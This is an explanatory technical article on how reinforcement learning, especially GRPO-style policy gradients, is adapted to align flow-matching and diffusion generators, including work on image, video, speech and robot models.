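# How the need for a stochastic policy limits which generative models reinforcement learning can align

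## What policy-gradient training asks of a generator

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images, video, sound or the movements of a robot. Developers first train it to imitate a large collection of examples, but the resulting model still makes mistakes. An image model may draw five giraffes for a prompt that specifies four, and a language model may write something fluent but false. Developers then train the model further to produce outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Researchers call this second stage alignment, whether the goal is to match human preferences or to meet the objective of a single task. In reinforcement learning, one of the main methods of alignment, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and the training program changes the network's parameters to raise the average score.

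Most reinforcement learning of this kind relies on a policy gradient. A policy is the rule by which a model picks its next action, such as the next word of a sentence. The policy is stochastic if the model draws the action from a probability distribution, and deterministic if the input fixes the action. A policy gradient raises expected reward by making sampled actions more or less probable according to the reward they earned, so it needs a generator that makes random choices with computable probabilities. Language models that write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time already make such choices. Many image and video models do not make them in a usable form, and neither do generators that finish in one network evaluation or language models that reason in continuous vectors. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports more than 200 papers around a single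 proposal for closing this gap, after growth that began in mid-2025.

### The score-function gradient

Write p_θ(x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ produces the output x, and R(x) for the reward of that output. The quantity to raise is the expected reward:

J(θ) = ∫ p_θ(x) R(x) dx

The reward function does not contain θ, so differentiation acts only on the probability:

∇J = ∫ R(x) ∇p_θ(x) dx

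This integral is not an average over the model's own outputs, which means that running the model many times would not estimate it. A standard identity repairs that. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so p ∇log p can stand in for ∇p:

∇J = ∫ p_θ(x) R(x) ∇log p_θ(x) dx = E[R(x) ∇log p_θ(x)]

A program can then estimate the gradient of expected reward by drawing a batch of outputs, multiplying each reward by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and averaging the products. This estimator is called the score-function gradient because statisticians call ∇log p_θ(x) the score. In reinforcement learning it is called REINFORCE, after a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. The score is the direction in parameter space that makes x more probable, and the reward scales the step in that direction. Under mild smoothness conditions the estimate is right on average, but its variance can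 be high, as *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes.

The formula uses the reward R only as a number and does not need its derivative, so the scorer can be a person, a unit test or an object detector that counts giraffes. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such estimators, attributes the method's generality to this, since it works with any reward that a program can evaluate. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns against confusing a differentiable policy with a differentiable environment, because only the policy's log-probability needs a gradient.

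Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from the reward R leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are, which makes the average of ∇log p zero. With a baseline near the average reward, an update raises the probability of outputs that did better than usual and lowers the probability of the rest. Learning therefore depends on differences between samples. If a model returns the same picture eight times for one prompt, all eight get the same reward, every difference from their average is zero, and the batch contains no information about what to change.

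Policy-gradient training requires a generator with varied samples to compare and a tractable likelihood. A likelihood is tractable if a program can efficiently compute the probability or density of the output (or of each step towards it) and differentiate it with respect to θ. A generator can meet either requirement without the other. A language model set to always take the top-scoring token has a probability for every token but gives the same output every time for a given prompt. A network that turns a random seed into a picture in one pass produces varied pictures, but there is usually no practical formula for the probability of any one of them.

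### Likelihood ratios and groups

Drawing samples is expensive, so practical algorithms use each batch for several updates. After the first update the batch comes from a slightly older model than the one in training. The correction is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a sampled action under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it:

r(θ) = p_θ(x) / p_old(x)

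Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that later methods borrow from heavily, combines this ratio with a safeguard. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, give its objective as the average of

min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the baseline, and ε is a small number. Take ε = 0.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the current model makes that action 20 per cent more probable than the old model did. For a negative advantage, the incentive ends once the probability has fallen by 20 per cent. The clipping keeps one lucky batch from dragging the model a long way.

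PPO still needs a likelihood. The gradient of the probability ratio r is r ∇log p_θ(x), and r equals 1 before the first update, so PPO starts out as the score-function gradient with an advantage in place of the raw reward. If anything, the requirement is stricter, because PPO needs probabilities under two versions of the model, accurate enough to distinguish a ratio of 1.1 from a ratio of 1.3.

PPO normally estimates the advantage with a second trained network, which costs memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that network. For each prompt it draws a group of G outputs and scores each one against the others:

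A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In GRPO, four pictures with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. GRPO then uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective, often with a KL penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. If every picture in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training, so GRPO depends on variety within each group.

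### Why language models qualify

A language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns these numbers z into probabilities: π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b). The program draws the next token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. Two runs on the same prompt soon diverge, which provides the variety that policy-gradient training needs. Finding the likelihood of an answer doesn't require running the network again, because it is the product of the token probabilities the network already computed while generating the answer.

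The gradient takes just as little computation. Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to three options, an example taken from Bista, and samples the middle one. The derivative of its log-probability with respect to the three underlying logits is (−0.2, +0.5, −0.3). A positive advantage raises the middle logit and lowers the other two. If the update raises the middle option's probability from 0.5 to 0.55, the likelihood ratio is 1.1. These calculations are all exact, and developers did not have to change how the model generates text to train it by reinforcement learning. The most widely used image models work differently.

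### Flow matching and its samplers

Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that carries random noise to data. Recent image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use a version with straight paths. Take a real image x_0 and an array x_1 of pure Gaussian noise of the same size, and mix them in proportion t, where t runs from 0 to 1:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, at t = 1 it is noise. As t increases the mixture moves at the constant velocity x_1 − x_0. The network v_θ(x_t, t) sees only the mixture and the time, and training minimizes the squared error between its output and that velocity. Many pairs of images and noise pass through the same mixture, so the network learns the average velocity there. (Some authors, Nahim and colleagues among them, put noise at 0 and data at 1. The mathematics does not change.)

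To make a new image, a program draws fresh noise x_1 and follows the velocity backwards in small steps:

x_(t−Δt) = x_t − Δt v_θ(x_t, t)

An ODE sampler solves an ordinary differential equation, so the initial noise fully determines its output. An SDE sampler solves a stochastic differential equation, adding fresh random noise at each step. With a suitable correction to the velocity, it can keep the same marginal distributions as the ODE sampler, meaning that partly denoised samples at each noise level are distributed the same way, regardless of the paths that produced them.

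*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between reinforcement learning's need for stochasticity and the deterministic nature of flow matching. The conflict is real, but an ODE sampler still gives varied outputs. Eight draws of initial noise lead to eight different pictures with different rewards, from which GRPO can compute advantages as usual. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) states more precisely that all the randomness in the ODE sampler comes from the initialization, while in the SDE sampler it comes from the initialization and every later step.

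The initial noise comes from a fixed Gaussian that does not depend on θ, so the gradient of its log-probability is zero, and rewarding a particular draw does not change the network. The parameters affect only the later steps, which are deterministic. Given x_t, the next state follows a point mass, or Dirac distribution, with probability one at a single point and zero everywhere else. After an update, the new model sends the same x_t to a slightly different point, so its probability of the old step is zero, however small the change. The ratio of new to old probability therefore jumps from one to zero and cannot guide gradual improvement.

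The score-function formula depends on a condition that *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* calls absolute continuity, which means that outputs possible before a small parameter change must remain possible after it. The survey gives an example where this fails. A number is drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, and the reward is the number itself. The expected reward is θ/2, so the true gradient is +1/2, but the formula returns −1/2 because it only reweights outputs within the existing range and misses the movement of the range's edge. A step of an ODE sampler is the extreme case because it has only one possible output, which moves when the parameters change.

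### The exact density and its price

There is a way round the point masses in principle. A single step has no density, but the finished image does, because the initial noise is random and the sampler carries that randomness through to the end. Probability is conserved along the way, like a fluid. Where the velocity field spreads trajectories apart the density thins out, and where it squeezes them together the density rises. Keeping account of this from data to noise gives

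log p_θ(x_0) = log p(x_1) + ∫ ∇·v_θ(x_t, t) dt, with t from 0 to 1

The divergence ∇·v is the rate at which the flow spreads out at a point. It is the sum, over all coordinates, of the derivative of the velocity's coordinate with respect to the same coordinate of the input.

Computing the divergence exactly is easy for a robot arm with seven joints. An image representation with 50,000 numbers would need about 50,000 derivative calculations at every step of the sampler, and training would then have to differentiate the total with respect to θ. Random projections can estimate the divergence with less computation, but they add noise, and the probability ratio is very sensitive to noise. An error of 1 in a log-probability multiplies the ratio by 2.7, far outside a clipping range of 20 per cent. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) train generative policies for simulated robots. In *Generative Online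 Reinforcement Learning*, they describe the calculation as computationally demanding and numerically delicate, and conclude that direct likelihood-based training is impractical without approximations.

Accounts of the obstacle differ slightly. In the Flow-GRPO work, Liu and colleagues say that the probability of a single step becomes computationally demanding because it requires estimating a divergence. *CrystalGRPO* (2026), which applies the same machinery to crystal structures, says that step probabilities are unavailable for deterministic transitions. *CrystalGRPO* is correct about single steps. The divergence calculation gives the density of the finished output, but a single deterministic step is a point mass, which has no useful probability ratio however much computing is used.

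An SDE sampler avoids both problems. Each of its steps is a Gaussian, centred on a mean μ_θ that the network determines, with variance σ²Δt for noise strength σ. The likelihood of a step then depends only on how far the sampled point x landed from the mean. *NormGuard* (2026) writes out the resulting ratio:

r(θ) = exp( (‖x − μ_old‖² − ‖x − μ_θ‖²) / (2σ²Δt) )

The program needs to compute only two squared distances. But it divides them by the noise variance, so the result becomes more sensitive to those distances as the noise gets smaller.

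### Why a little noise is not enough

A good reason to keep the noise small during training is that users of an image model generally run the noiseless ODE sampler, which may benefit less from an update that helps a noisy one. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) study the common practice of training a controller with noise and switching the noise off for use. They observe that less noise in training brings the training objective closer to the deployed controller's performance, but can also slow learning severely.

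Let the action be a = m + s e, where m is the parameter to train, e is a standard normal random number and s is the strength of the noise. Let the reward be R = a + c for some constant c. The expected reward is m + c, so the true gradient with respect to m is 1 at every noise strength. The log-density of the action is −(a − m)²/(2s²) plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to m is (a − m)/s², which equals e/s. The score-function estimate from one sample is therefore

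(e/s) R = (e/s)(m + c + s e) = (m + c) e/s + e²

The average of e is 0 and the average of e² is 1, so the estimate is right on average. Its variance is (m + c)²/s² + 2. With m + c = 1, the variance is 102 at s = 0.1 and 10,002 at s = 0.01. To get within about 10 per cent of the true gradient (one standard error), a program would have to average 10,200 samples in the first case and about a million in the second.

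Most of this variance comes from multiplying the constant part of the reward, which doesn't depend on the action, by a large random number. Subtracting a baseline of exactly m + c removes it and leaves an estimate of e², which has variance 2 at any noise strength. On this evidence, a very small s would be harmless.

That conclusion requires the reward to depend only on the action. If the reward also includes independent noise of variance q, the variance is 2 + q/s² even with the perfect baseline. The table uses m + c = 1, and its last column uses q = 0.01, which means a random error of about 0.1 in each reward.

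| Noise strength s | No baseline | Perfect baseline | Perfect baseline, noisy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10,002 | 2 | 102 |

At s = 0.01, the actions differ by about 0.01, so their true rewards also differ by about 0.01, while the error in the observed rewards is ten times as large. Only about 1 per cent of the variance in the observed rewards therefore comes from the actions. Neither GRPO's division by the standard deviation nor a larger learning rate increases that share, because both scale the signal and the error equally.

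A generator that works in many steps has reward noise by construction, even with a good scorer. For any one denoising step, the initial noise and the random draws at all the other steps change the final reward for reasons unrelated to that step, and subtracting a group's average reward removes only the part of this variation that its members share. The variance also grows with the number of coordinates, because each coordinate's random variation acts as reward noise for all the others. If the earlier calculation is repeated with d numbers instead of one, a reward that is linear in all of them, a perfect baseline and no noise in the reward itself, the total variance is d + 1 times the squared length of the true gradient.

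The one-dimensional result agrees with the wider literature. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014) cite a proof that the variance of the gradient for a Gaussian policy is proportional to 1/σ², and note that it grows to infinity as the policy becomes deterministic. A gradient does exist at zero noise, but computing it takes a different kind of information about the reward. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that, in a small test with Gaussian policies, clipping prevented catastrophic instability but didn't reduce the variance much. The effect also appears in full-scale image models. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, the reward rose more slowly with a noise setting of 0.1 than with 0.7.

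Shrinking the noise keeps the likelihood formula valid but leaves the estimator with little signal. Researchers have addressed this problem in five ways: making the sampler properly stochastic, replacing the likelihood with the denoising loss, differentiating the reward through the sampler, learning from preference pairs, and perturbing the generator and comparing the results.

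## The case for making the sampler stochastic

Researchers who make the sampler stochastic argue that flow-matching models can meet the requirements of a policy gradient without retraining, because the same velocity network can drive a noisy or a noiseless sampler. Reinforcement learning then works with any reward that a program can evaluate, and users can return to the noiseless sampler afterwards. The idea began with diffusion models, an earlier family of image generators whose usual samplers were already noisy.

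### Denoising as a series of random choices

A diffusion model learns to undo a process that adds Gaussian noise to an image in many small steps. At each step of the usual sampler, the network computes the mean of a Gaussian, and the program draws the next, slightly cleaner image from that Gaussian. In 2023, two groups independently treated each draw as an action.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, described generation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions. The state consists of the prompt, the step number t and the current noisy image. The action is the next image in the sequence, and the reward arrives only after the last step. Many paths lead to the same final image, so its probability is too expensive to compute, but each step has a Gaussian density with a known mean and variance.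 The gradient of expected reward becomes

∇J = E[ R(x_0) Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t) ]

This is the score-function formula with the log-probability of the whole path replacing that of the output. The substitution is exact because the reward depends only on where the path ends. Black and colleagues called the method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). A version with likelihood ratios and clipping did slightly better than the plain one, probably because it allows several updates per batch.

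Their choice of rewards used the freedom that the formula gives. One reward was the size of the image file after JPEG compression, which prompts cannot control because captions rarely mention it. The model dropped backgrounds and smoothed what remained when training favoured small files, and added sharp edges and fine-grained noise when it favoured large ones. Another reward measured how well a vision-language model's description of each picture matched the prompt. The original model never succeeded on some prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Training on such a prompt alone would have had no successes to reinforce, but results on it improved because gains on other prompts carried over.

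*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses the same decision process, takes its reward from a model of human ratings, and adds a KL penalty. The KL divergence between the new and the original model's final images has no closed form, for the same reason that the likelihood has none. Fan and colleagues proved that it never exceeds the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, each of which is between two Gaussians. They also kept the variance of every step constant and trained only the mean, so the policy stayed stochastic throughout.

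### From an ODE to an SDE

DDPO and DPOK rely on noise during sampling, but flow matching's ODE sampler is deterministic. Flow-GRPO (Liu et al.) adds noise while preserving the ODE sampler's marginal distributions.

Let p_t be the marginal distribution at time t. Adding noise of strength σ_t spreads this distribution out in the way that heat spreads, at a rate of (σ_t²/2) ∇²p_t. To keep the marginals unchanged, the sampler needs an extra drift that undoes the spreading. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p, now with derivatives with respect to the image, gives

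(σ_t²/2) ∇²p_t = ∇·( p_t (σ_t²/2) ∇log p_t )

A drift f changes a density at the rate −∇·(p_t f). A drift of (σ_t²/2) ∇log p_t therefore contributes the same expression with the opposite sign, and the two effects cancel. Adding this drift to the sampler's ordinary motion gives the SDE

dx_t = ( v_θ(x_t, t) − (σ_t²/2) ∇log p_t(x_t) ) dt + σ_t dw

Generation runs from t = 1 down to t = 0, so dt is negative and the term with the minus sign pushes the sample towards denser regions. The symbol dw stands for fresh Gaussian noise. Liu and colleagues reach the same equation through a longer derivation. They construct a noisy process that runs from image to noise, then reverse it with a standard formula.

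The vector ∇log p_t(x_t) is also called a score, although it differentiates with respect to the image and not the parameters. A flow-matching network has no output for it, but the velocity determines it. For a given clean image x_0, the mixture x_t is Gaussian with mean (1 − t) x_0 and standard deviation t, so its score is −(x_t − (1 − t) x_0)/t², which equals −x_1/t. Averaging over all the pairs of image and noise that could have produced x_t gives

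∇log p_t(x_t) = −E[x_1 | x_t] / t

Every such pair satisfies x_1 = x_t + (1 − t)(x_1 − x_0), and an ideal velocity network outputs the average of x_1 − x_0. The average noise is therefore

n_θ = x_t + (1 − t) v_θ(x_t, t)

In other words, the program can estimate the noise in a partly denoised image by following the velocity in a straight line to t = 1. Substituting this estimate into the SDE and taking a step of size Δt, now as a positive number, yields the update rule:

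x_(t−Δt) = x_t − Δt v_θ − Δt (σ_t² / 2t) n_θ + σ_t √Δt ε

Without the last two terms, this is the ODE sampler. The term with n_θ removes a small share of the estimated noise, and the term with ε, a standard Gaussian array, adds fresh noise in its place.

Suppose that t = 0.5, σ_t = 0.7 and Δt = 0.1, leaving out the ordinary velocity step. The mixture contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the estimate n_θ is right, subtracting 0.049 n_θ lowers this to 0.451. Adding fresh noise with a variance of 0.049 then raises it to √(0.451² + 0.049) ≈ 0.502, because variances add. The image is about as noisy as before, but part of the noise is new.

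Liu and colleagues set the strength of the noise to

σ_t = a √( t / (1 − t) )

where the noise level a is a number that the developer chooses. With a = 0.7, σ_t is 2.1 at t = 0.9, 0.7 at t = 0.5 and 0.23 at t = 0.1. The sampler is most random while the layout of the picture is still open, and the randomness fades as the details settle. The formula is infinite at t = 1, so a program has to limit the noise in the very first step.

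The new sampler preserves the marginals only if the score is exact and the steps are infinitely small. In practice, the network approximates the score, and the sampler takes perhaps ten or forty steps. Training can also make the score less accurate, because the formula for n_θ assumes that the network outputs an average velocity, and optimizing the reward does not enforce this. These errors cause artifacts when there are few steps, and a reward gap between the noisy and noiseless samplers.

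### What an update changes

Each step of the new sampler draws from a Gaussian with mean μ_θ and variance σ_t²Δt, so GRPO applies as it does to text.

The gradient of the step's log-density with respect to its mean is ε/(σ_t √Δt). If an image's reward is above its group's average, the update shifts the mean of each step towards the noise ε that the sampler added there, and if the reward is below average, it shifts the mean away. Over many samples, the random deviations that tended to raise the reward become part of the velocity. The ODE sampler uses the same velocity network, so an improvement can remain when the developer switches the noise off.

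The KL penalty is also simple, because the new model and the reference model (a frozen copy of the starting point) have the same variance at each step:

KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ_t²Δt) = (Δt/2) ( σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t )² ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

The penalty is a weighted squared difference between two velocities, so computing it requires only one extra evaluation of the reference network. With Flow-GRPO's choice of σ_t, the weight is proportional to 1/σ_t². The penalty for the same change in velocity is therefore 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, which restrains changes to fine detail far more than changes to layout.

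### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with groups of 24 images per prompt. One of their tasks was GenEval, a benchmark whose prompts specify the number, colour and position of objects, and an object detector checks the images. For counting, the reward is 1 minus the relative error, so a picture of five giraffes earns 0.75 if the prompt specified four. Accuracy on GenEval rose from 63 to 95 per cent. The gain was largest for relative position, from 24 to 99 per cent, while counting rose from 50 to 95 per cent.

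In a second task, the model had to draw signs showing a given text, and the reward depended on how many single-character edits separated the drawn text from the requested text. Accuracy on this task rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

The model also improved on prompts outside its training set. After training on 60 classes of objects, its accuracy on 20 other classes rose from 64 to 90 per cent. After training on prompts for two, three or four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent, though this was still well below its accuracy on the counts used in training. On a separate benchmark with quite different objects and relationships, most scores improved, but the score for textures fell slightly.

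Training used 10 denoising steps per image, while the finished model used its normal 40. The shorter schedule produced visibly worse images, with shifted colours and blurred details. This did little harm because GRPO only compares images within a group, and every image in the group came from the same short schedule. Using fewer steps made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Cutting the schedule to five steps brought no consistent gain.

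The noise level, a, mattered more. Raising a from 0.1 to 0.7 sped up training, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Levels above 1.0 ruined the images so badly that they earned no reward, and training failed.

### How much noise, and at which steps

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, converted the sampler in the same way at about the same time, but kept the noise strength constant at 0.3. On the image model FLUX, they also found limits in both directions, as less noise led to clearly lower rewards and more noise sometimes left the trained model producing grainy pictures. Their experiments covered two image models, a text-to-video model and a model that animates a still image. The text-to-video model's score for motion quality rose from 1.37 to 3.85. They used ODE samplers for evaluation, so these gains did not depend on keeping the training noise at deployment.

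However, a stochastic sampler alone did not make training stable. When Xue and colleagues combined DDPO's objective with the new SDE, training always diverged. DanceGRPO compares each sample with others for the same prompt, whereas DDPO computes advantages across prompts. It also starts every sample in a group from the same initial noise. With separate starting noise, video training became unstable and the model exploited flaws in the reward. Sharing the noise removes reward differences that come from the starting point rather than the denoising steps, but it also limits each group to outputs the sampler can reach from that point.

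Making the sampler stochastic does not protect against a poor reward. Xue and colleagues trained FLUX with a single reward, the human preference model HPS-v2.1. Its HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561, and its pictures took on an unnatural, oily look. Adding a second reward for how well the picture matched the prompt raised the GenEval score to 0.687, though the HPS-v2.1 score rose less than it had with the single reward.

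DanceGRPO adds noise at every step but trains on only a random 60 per cent of them, to save computation. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at only some steps. It uses the SDE sampler for four consecutive steps out of 25 and the ODE sampler for the rest, and GRPO trains only on those four. This four-step window starts at the noisy end of the denoising process, where the sampler fixes the overall composition, and moves one step towards the clean end after every 25 training iterations.

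The ODE and SDE samplers can be mixed because both preserve the same marginals. An image that leaves either one has the right distribution to enter the other. Li and colleagues prove this for smooth noise schedules and well-behaved velocities and scores, up to errors from finite steps and an approximate score.

The table shows their results for FLUX on ImageReward, a model of human preferences in which higher is better.

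| Method | Noisy steps | Steps used in training | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | none | none | 1.088 |
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 14 | 1.436 |
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 4 (random) | 1.335 |
| MixGRPO | 4 | 4 | 1.629 |

MixGRPO did much better than DanceGRPO when each trained on four steps. A likely reason is that DanceGRPO's other 21 steps are still random, which adds noise to the reward. MixGRPO also scored higher on ImageReward when HPS-v2.1 was the only training reward, reaching 1.396 against DanceGRPO's 1.141.

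Having a window mattered more than moving it. Keeping the window at the first steps gave a score of 1.580, and moving it to random positions gave 1.513. Even a single-step window gave 1.629, although a different quality score was noticeably lower than with four steps. Li and colleagues also applied the method to an 80-billion-parameter image model, and training remained stable.

BranchGRPO and TreeGRPO pursue the same goal by letting several samples share their early steps, which need computing only once, and then branch. Samples that branch at a given step have identical histories up to that point, so any difference in their rewards must come from later steps.

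### Robots, speech and crystals

Little in the derivation depends on images. Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods lists applications to video, speech enhancement, 3D objects and robot control, and *CrystalGRPO* extends the conversion to crystal structures.

*π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains two robot controllers, π_0 and π_0.5, that use flow matching to turn camera images and a written command into a short sequence of movements. The reward comes from a simulated environment after the robot has moved, so each decision about how to move contains a second series of decisions, the denoising steps. The paper's Flow-SDE method makes the sampler stochastic using the conversion from Flow-GRPO. For each sequence of movements, it adds noise at one randomly chosen denoising step and leaves the others deterministic. Across four sets of simulated tasks, π_0's average success rate rose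 from 51.1 to 78.7 per cent.

Chen and colleagues measured success with and without the training noise. The table gives π_0's success rates on one set of tasks, before reinforcement learning and after 100 training steps.

| Noise level | Before, noisy | Before, noiseless | After, noisy | After, noiseless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62.3% | 65.2% | 59.5% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 46.6% | 65.2% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

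At the higher noise level, the robot initially failed more than half the time during training, but the controller learned far more. It then performed slightly better without the noise than with it, as advocates of stochastic samplers would hope. At the lower level, training was unstable. Chen and colleagues attribute this to much larger gradients, which fits the factor of 1/σ_t in each step's gradient. The gains carried over to altered environments in two of three tests, but not to manipulation tasks different from those in training.

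Their other method, Flow-Noise, adds Gaussian noise around the ODE sampler's step without the correction that would preserve the original marginals. A small extra network learns how much noise to add, and developers discard it after training. Flow-Noise raised π_0's average success rate to 80.3 per cent, slightly higher than Flow-SDE did. For these controllers at least, random steps with a tractable likelihood seem to have mattered more than matching the marginals exactly.

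*FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two existing speech synthesis systems that imitate a speaker from a short recording. These systems put noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1, so the update rule is the same except that its signs change and t is swapped with 1 − t. The method adds noise at only two early denoising steps. The rewards measured similarity to the speaker's voice, the accuracy of an automatic transcript, and sound quality. Both systems improved in voice similarity and perceived quality, and F5-TTS also became easier to understand. The other system, CosyVoice 3.0, uses a separate language model to decide what sounds to make, so training its flow-matching part mainly affected acoustic detail.

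An earlier project took a more expensive route to a stochastic policy. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *F5R-TTS*, changed the last layer of F5-TTS so that it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for the velocity in place of a single value. They trained this network from the start to minimize

(μ − (x_1 − x_0))² / (2s²) + log s

which is the negative log-likelihood of the true velocity under a Gaussian, apart from a constant. Each prediction then has a density, which GRPO can use directly. This stage took a million updates on 7,226 hours of Mandarin speech, compared with 1,100 updates on 100 hours for the reinforcement learning that followed.

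The new output layer alone helped little. On ordinary sentences it lowered the share of wrongly transcribed words from 2.10 to 2.01 per cent and slightly reduced similarity to the speaker. GRPO then lowered the error rate to 1.48 per cent and raised similarity above the original system's. The policy gradient worked with a learned variance, but a developer who wants to improve an existing model would first have to train a new version of it. Wang and colleagues started from the published F5-TTS model and trained about 10 million added parameters, or 2.8 per cent of its flow-matching network.

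## The case for replacing the likelihood with the denoising loss

Researchers who make the sampler stochastic assume that reinforcement learning must act on the reverse process, which removes noise step by step to produce an image. Others trace the whole difficulty to that assumption. A flow-matching model also has a forward process, which adds noise to a clean image and is random by design. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that a model has one forward process but many reverse ones, depending on the sampler, and ask whether reinforcement learning could use the forward one instead.

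The forward process works on any finished image, whatever sampler made it. Training can therefore reuse the model's original loss on images the model generates, mixing each image x_0 with fresh noise x_1 and comparing the network's output with the correct velocity, x_1 − x_0. The reward affects training only through the weight given to each image.

### One action instead of many

DDPO and Flow-GRPO treat every denoising step as an action. The alternative is to treat the whole generation as a single action, as if a language model chose its entire answer at once. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes both formulations, which have different practical requirements.

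| | Each step is an action | The whole generation is one action |
|---|---|---|
| State | prompt, time and noisy image | prompt |
| Action | next, slightly cleaner image | finished image |
| Probability to compute | next image, given the noisy one | finished image, given the prompt |
| Sampler during training | noisy at the steps in training | any |
| What the program must store | noisy images along the path | finished images |

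Treating the generation of an image as a single action lets a developer use a fast ODE sampler, including higher-order ones that need fewer steps. The number of sampling steps no longer determines the number of noise levels used in training, so a program could sample in 20 steps and train at four noise levels. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that discarding the intermediate images saves memory. A single action also simplifies credit assignment. In *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025) note that treating each denoising step as an action multiplies the number of decisions by the number of steps, typically 10 to 50, which makes it harder to work out which decisions earned the reward.

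The probability in the right-hand column is hard to compute. A single noisy step has a simple Gaussian density, but finding the density of a finished image requires the compute-heavy divergence calculation. Some methods approximate this density with the denoising loss, while others use the loss without any likelihood.

### A bound in place of the log-probability

The approximation relies on the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable lower bound on a model's log-likelihood. For flow matching with straight paths it is

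log p_θ(x_0) ≥ C − E[ ((1 − t)/t) ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − (x_1 − x_0)‖² ]

where C does not depend on θ and the average runs over random times and noise. If the network predicts the velocity well for noised copies of a picture, the bound on that picture's probability is high. Some methods that learn from preference pairs use the same bound.

McAllister and colleagues built a policy-gradient algorithm on this idea, called flow policy optimization (FPO). Let L_θ(x_0) be the average denoising loss for one output. FPO replaces the likelihood ratio in PPO with

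r̂(θ) = exp( L_old(x_0) − L_θ(x_0) )

If an update lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.40, the ratio is e^0.1, or about 1.11. The program uses the same times and noise for both losses, so the difference comes from the change in the network. *ReFPO* (2026) describes this ratio as an estimate of the ratio of two ELBOs, and *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) stresses that it is not the exact likelihood ratio.

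How far the two differ depends on the ELBO gap D, the amount by which the bound falls short of the true log-likelihood. Substituting log p − D for each bound gives

r̂ = (p_θ / p_old) × exp(D_old − D_θ)

McAllister and colleagues consider the extra factor harmless because raising r̂ either makes the output more probable or tightens the bound. This is reasonable for outputs with a positive advantage. When the advantage is negative, training lowers r̂, which it can do by loosening the bound without making the bad output any less likely.

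The estimate is also biased upward when the program averages only a few draws of time and noise. Suppose the true loss difference is zero, but single draws give +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The true ratio is 1, but the single-draw estimates, e^0.5 and e^−0.5, average 1.13. McAllister and colleagues argue that the gradient still points in the right direction on average. This holds exactly for the first update on a batch, when every ratio equals 1, but only approximately for later updates, because the ratio and the gradient then depend on the same draws.

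On eight of ten simulated robot control tasks, FPO beat both PPO with a Gaussian policy and a method that treats denoising steps as actions. It averaged a reward of 759 across the ten tasks with eight draws of time and noise per action, and 692 with one. In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had to imitate recorded human movements using information about its pelvis alone. FPO succeeded 54.3 per cent of the time and Gaussian PPO 29.8 per cent, although PPO was slightly ahead when the controller received targets for every joint. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) later presented an updated version, FPO++, that succeeds in real-world robot tasks.

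### Why the early versions did badly on images

The oldest way to put a reward into the denoising loss is reward-weighted regression. The model generates images, and the program then trains it on those images, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. In one variant, the program keeps only images above a reward threshold, which amounts to repeated fine-tuning on filtered images. Lee and colleagues proposed the original version for diffusion models in 2023, and *Diffusion Controller* (2026) calls it a heuristic. Black and colleagues concluded that the procedure has no theoretical justification for diffusion models and optimizes the expected reward only very approximately. It also performed worse than DDPO, according to *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023).

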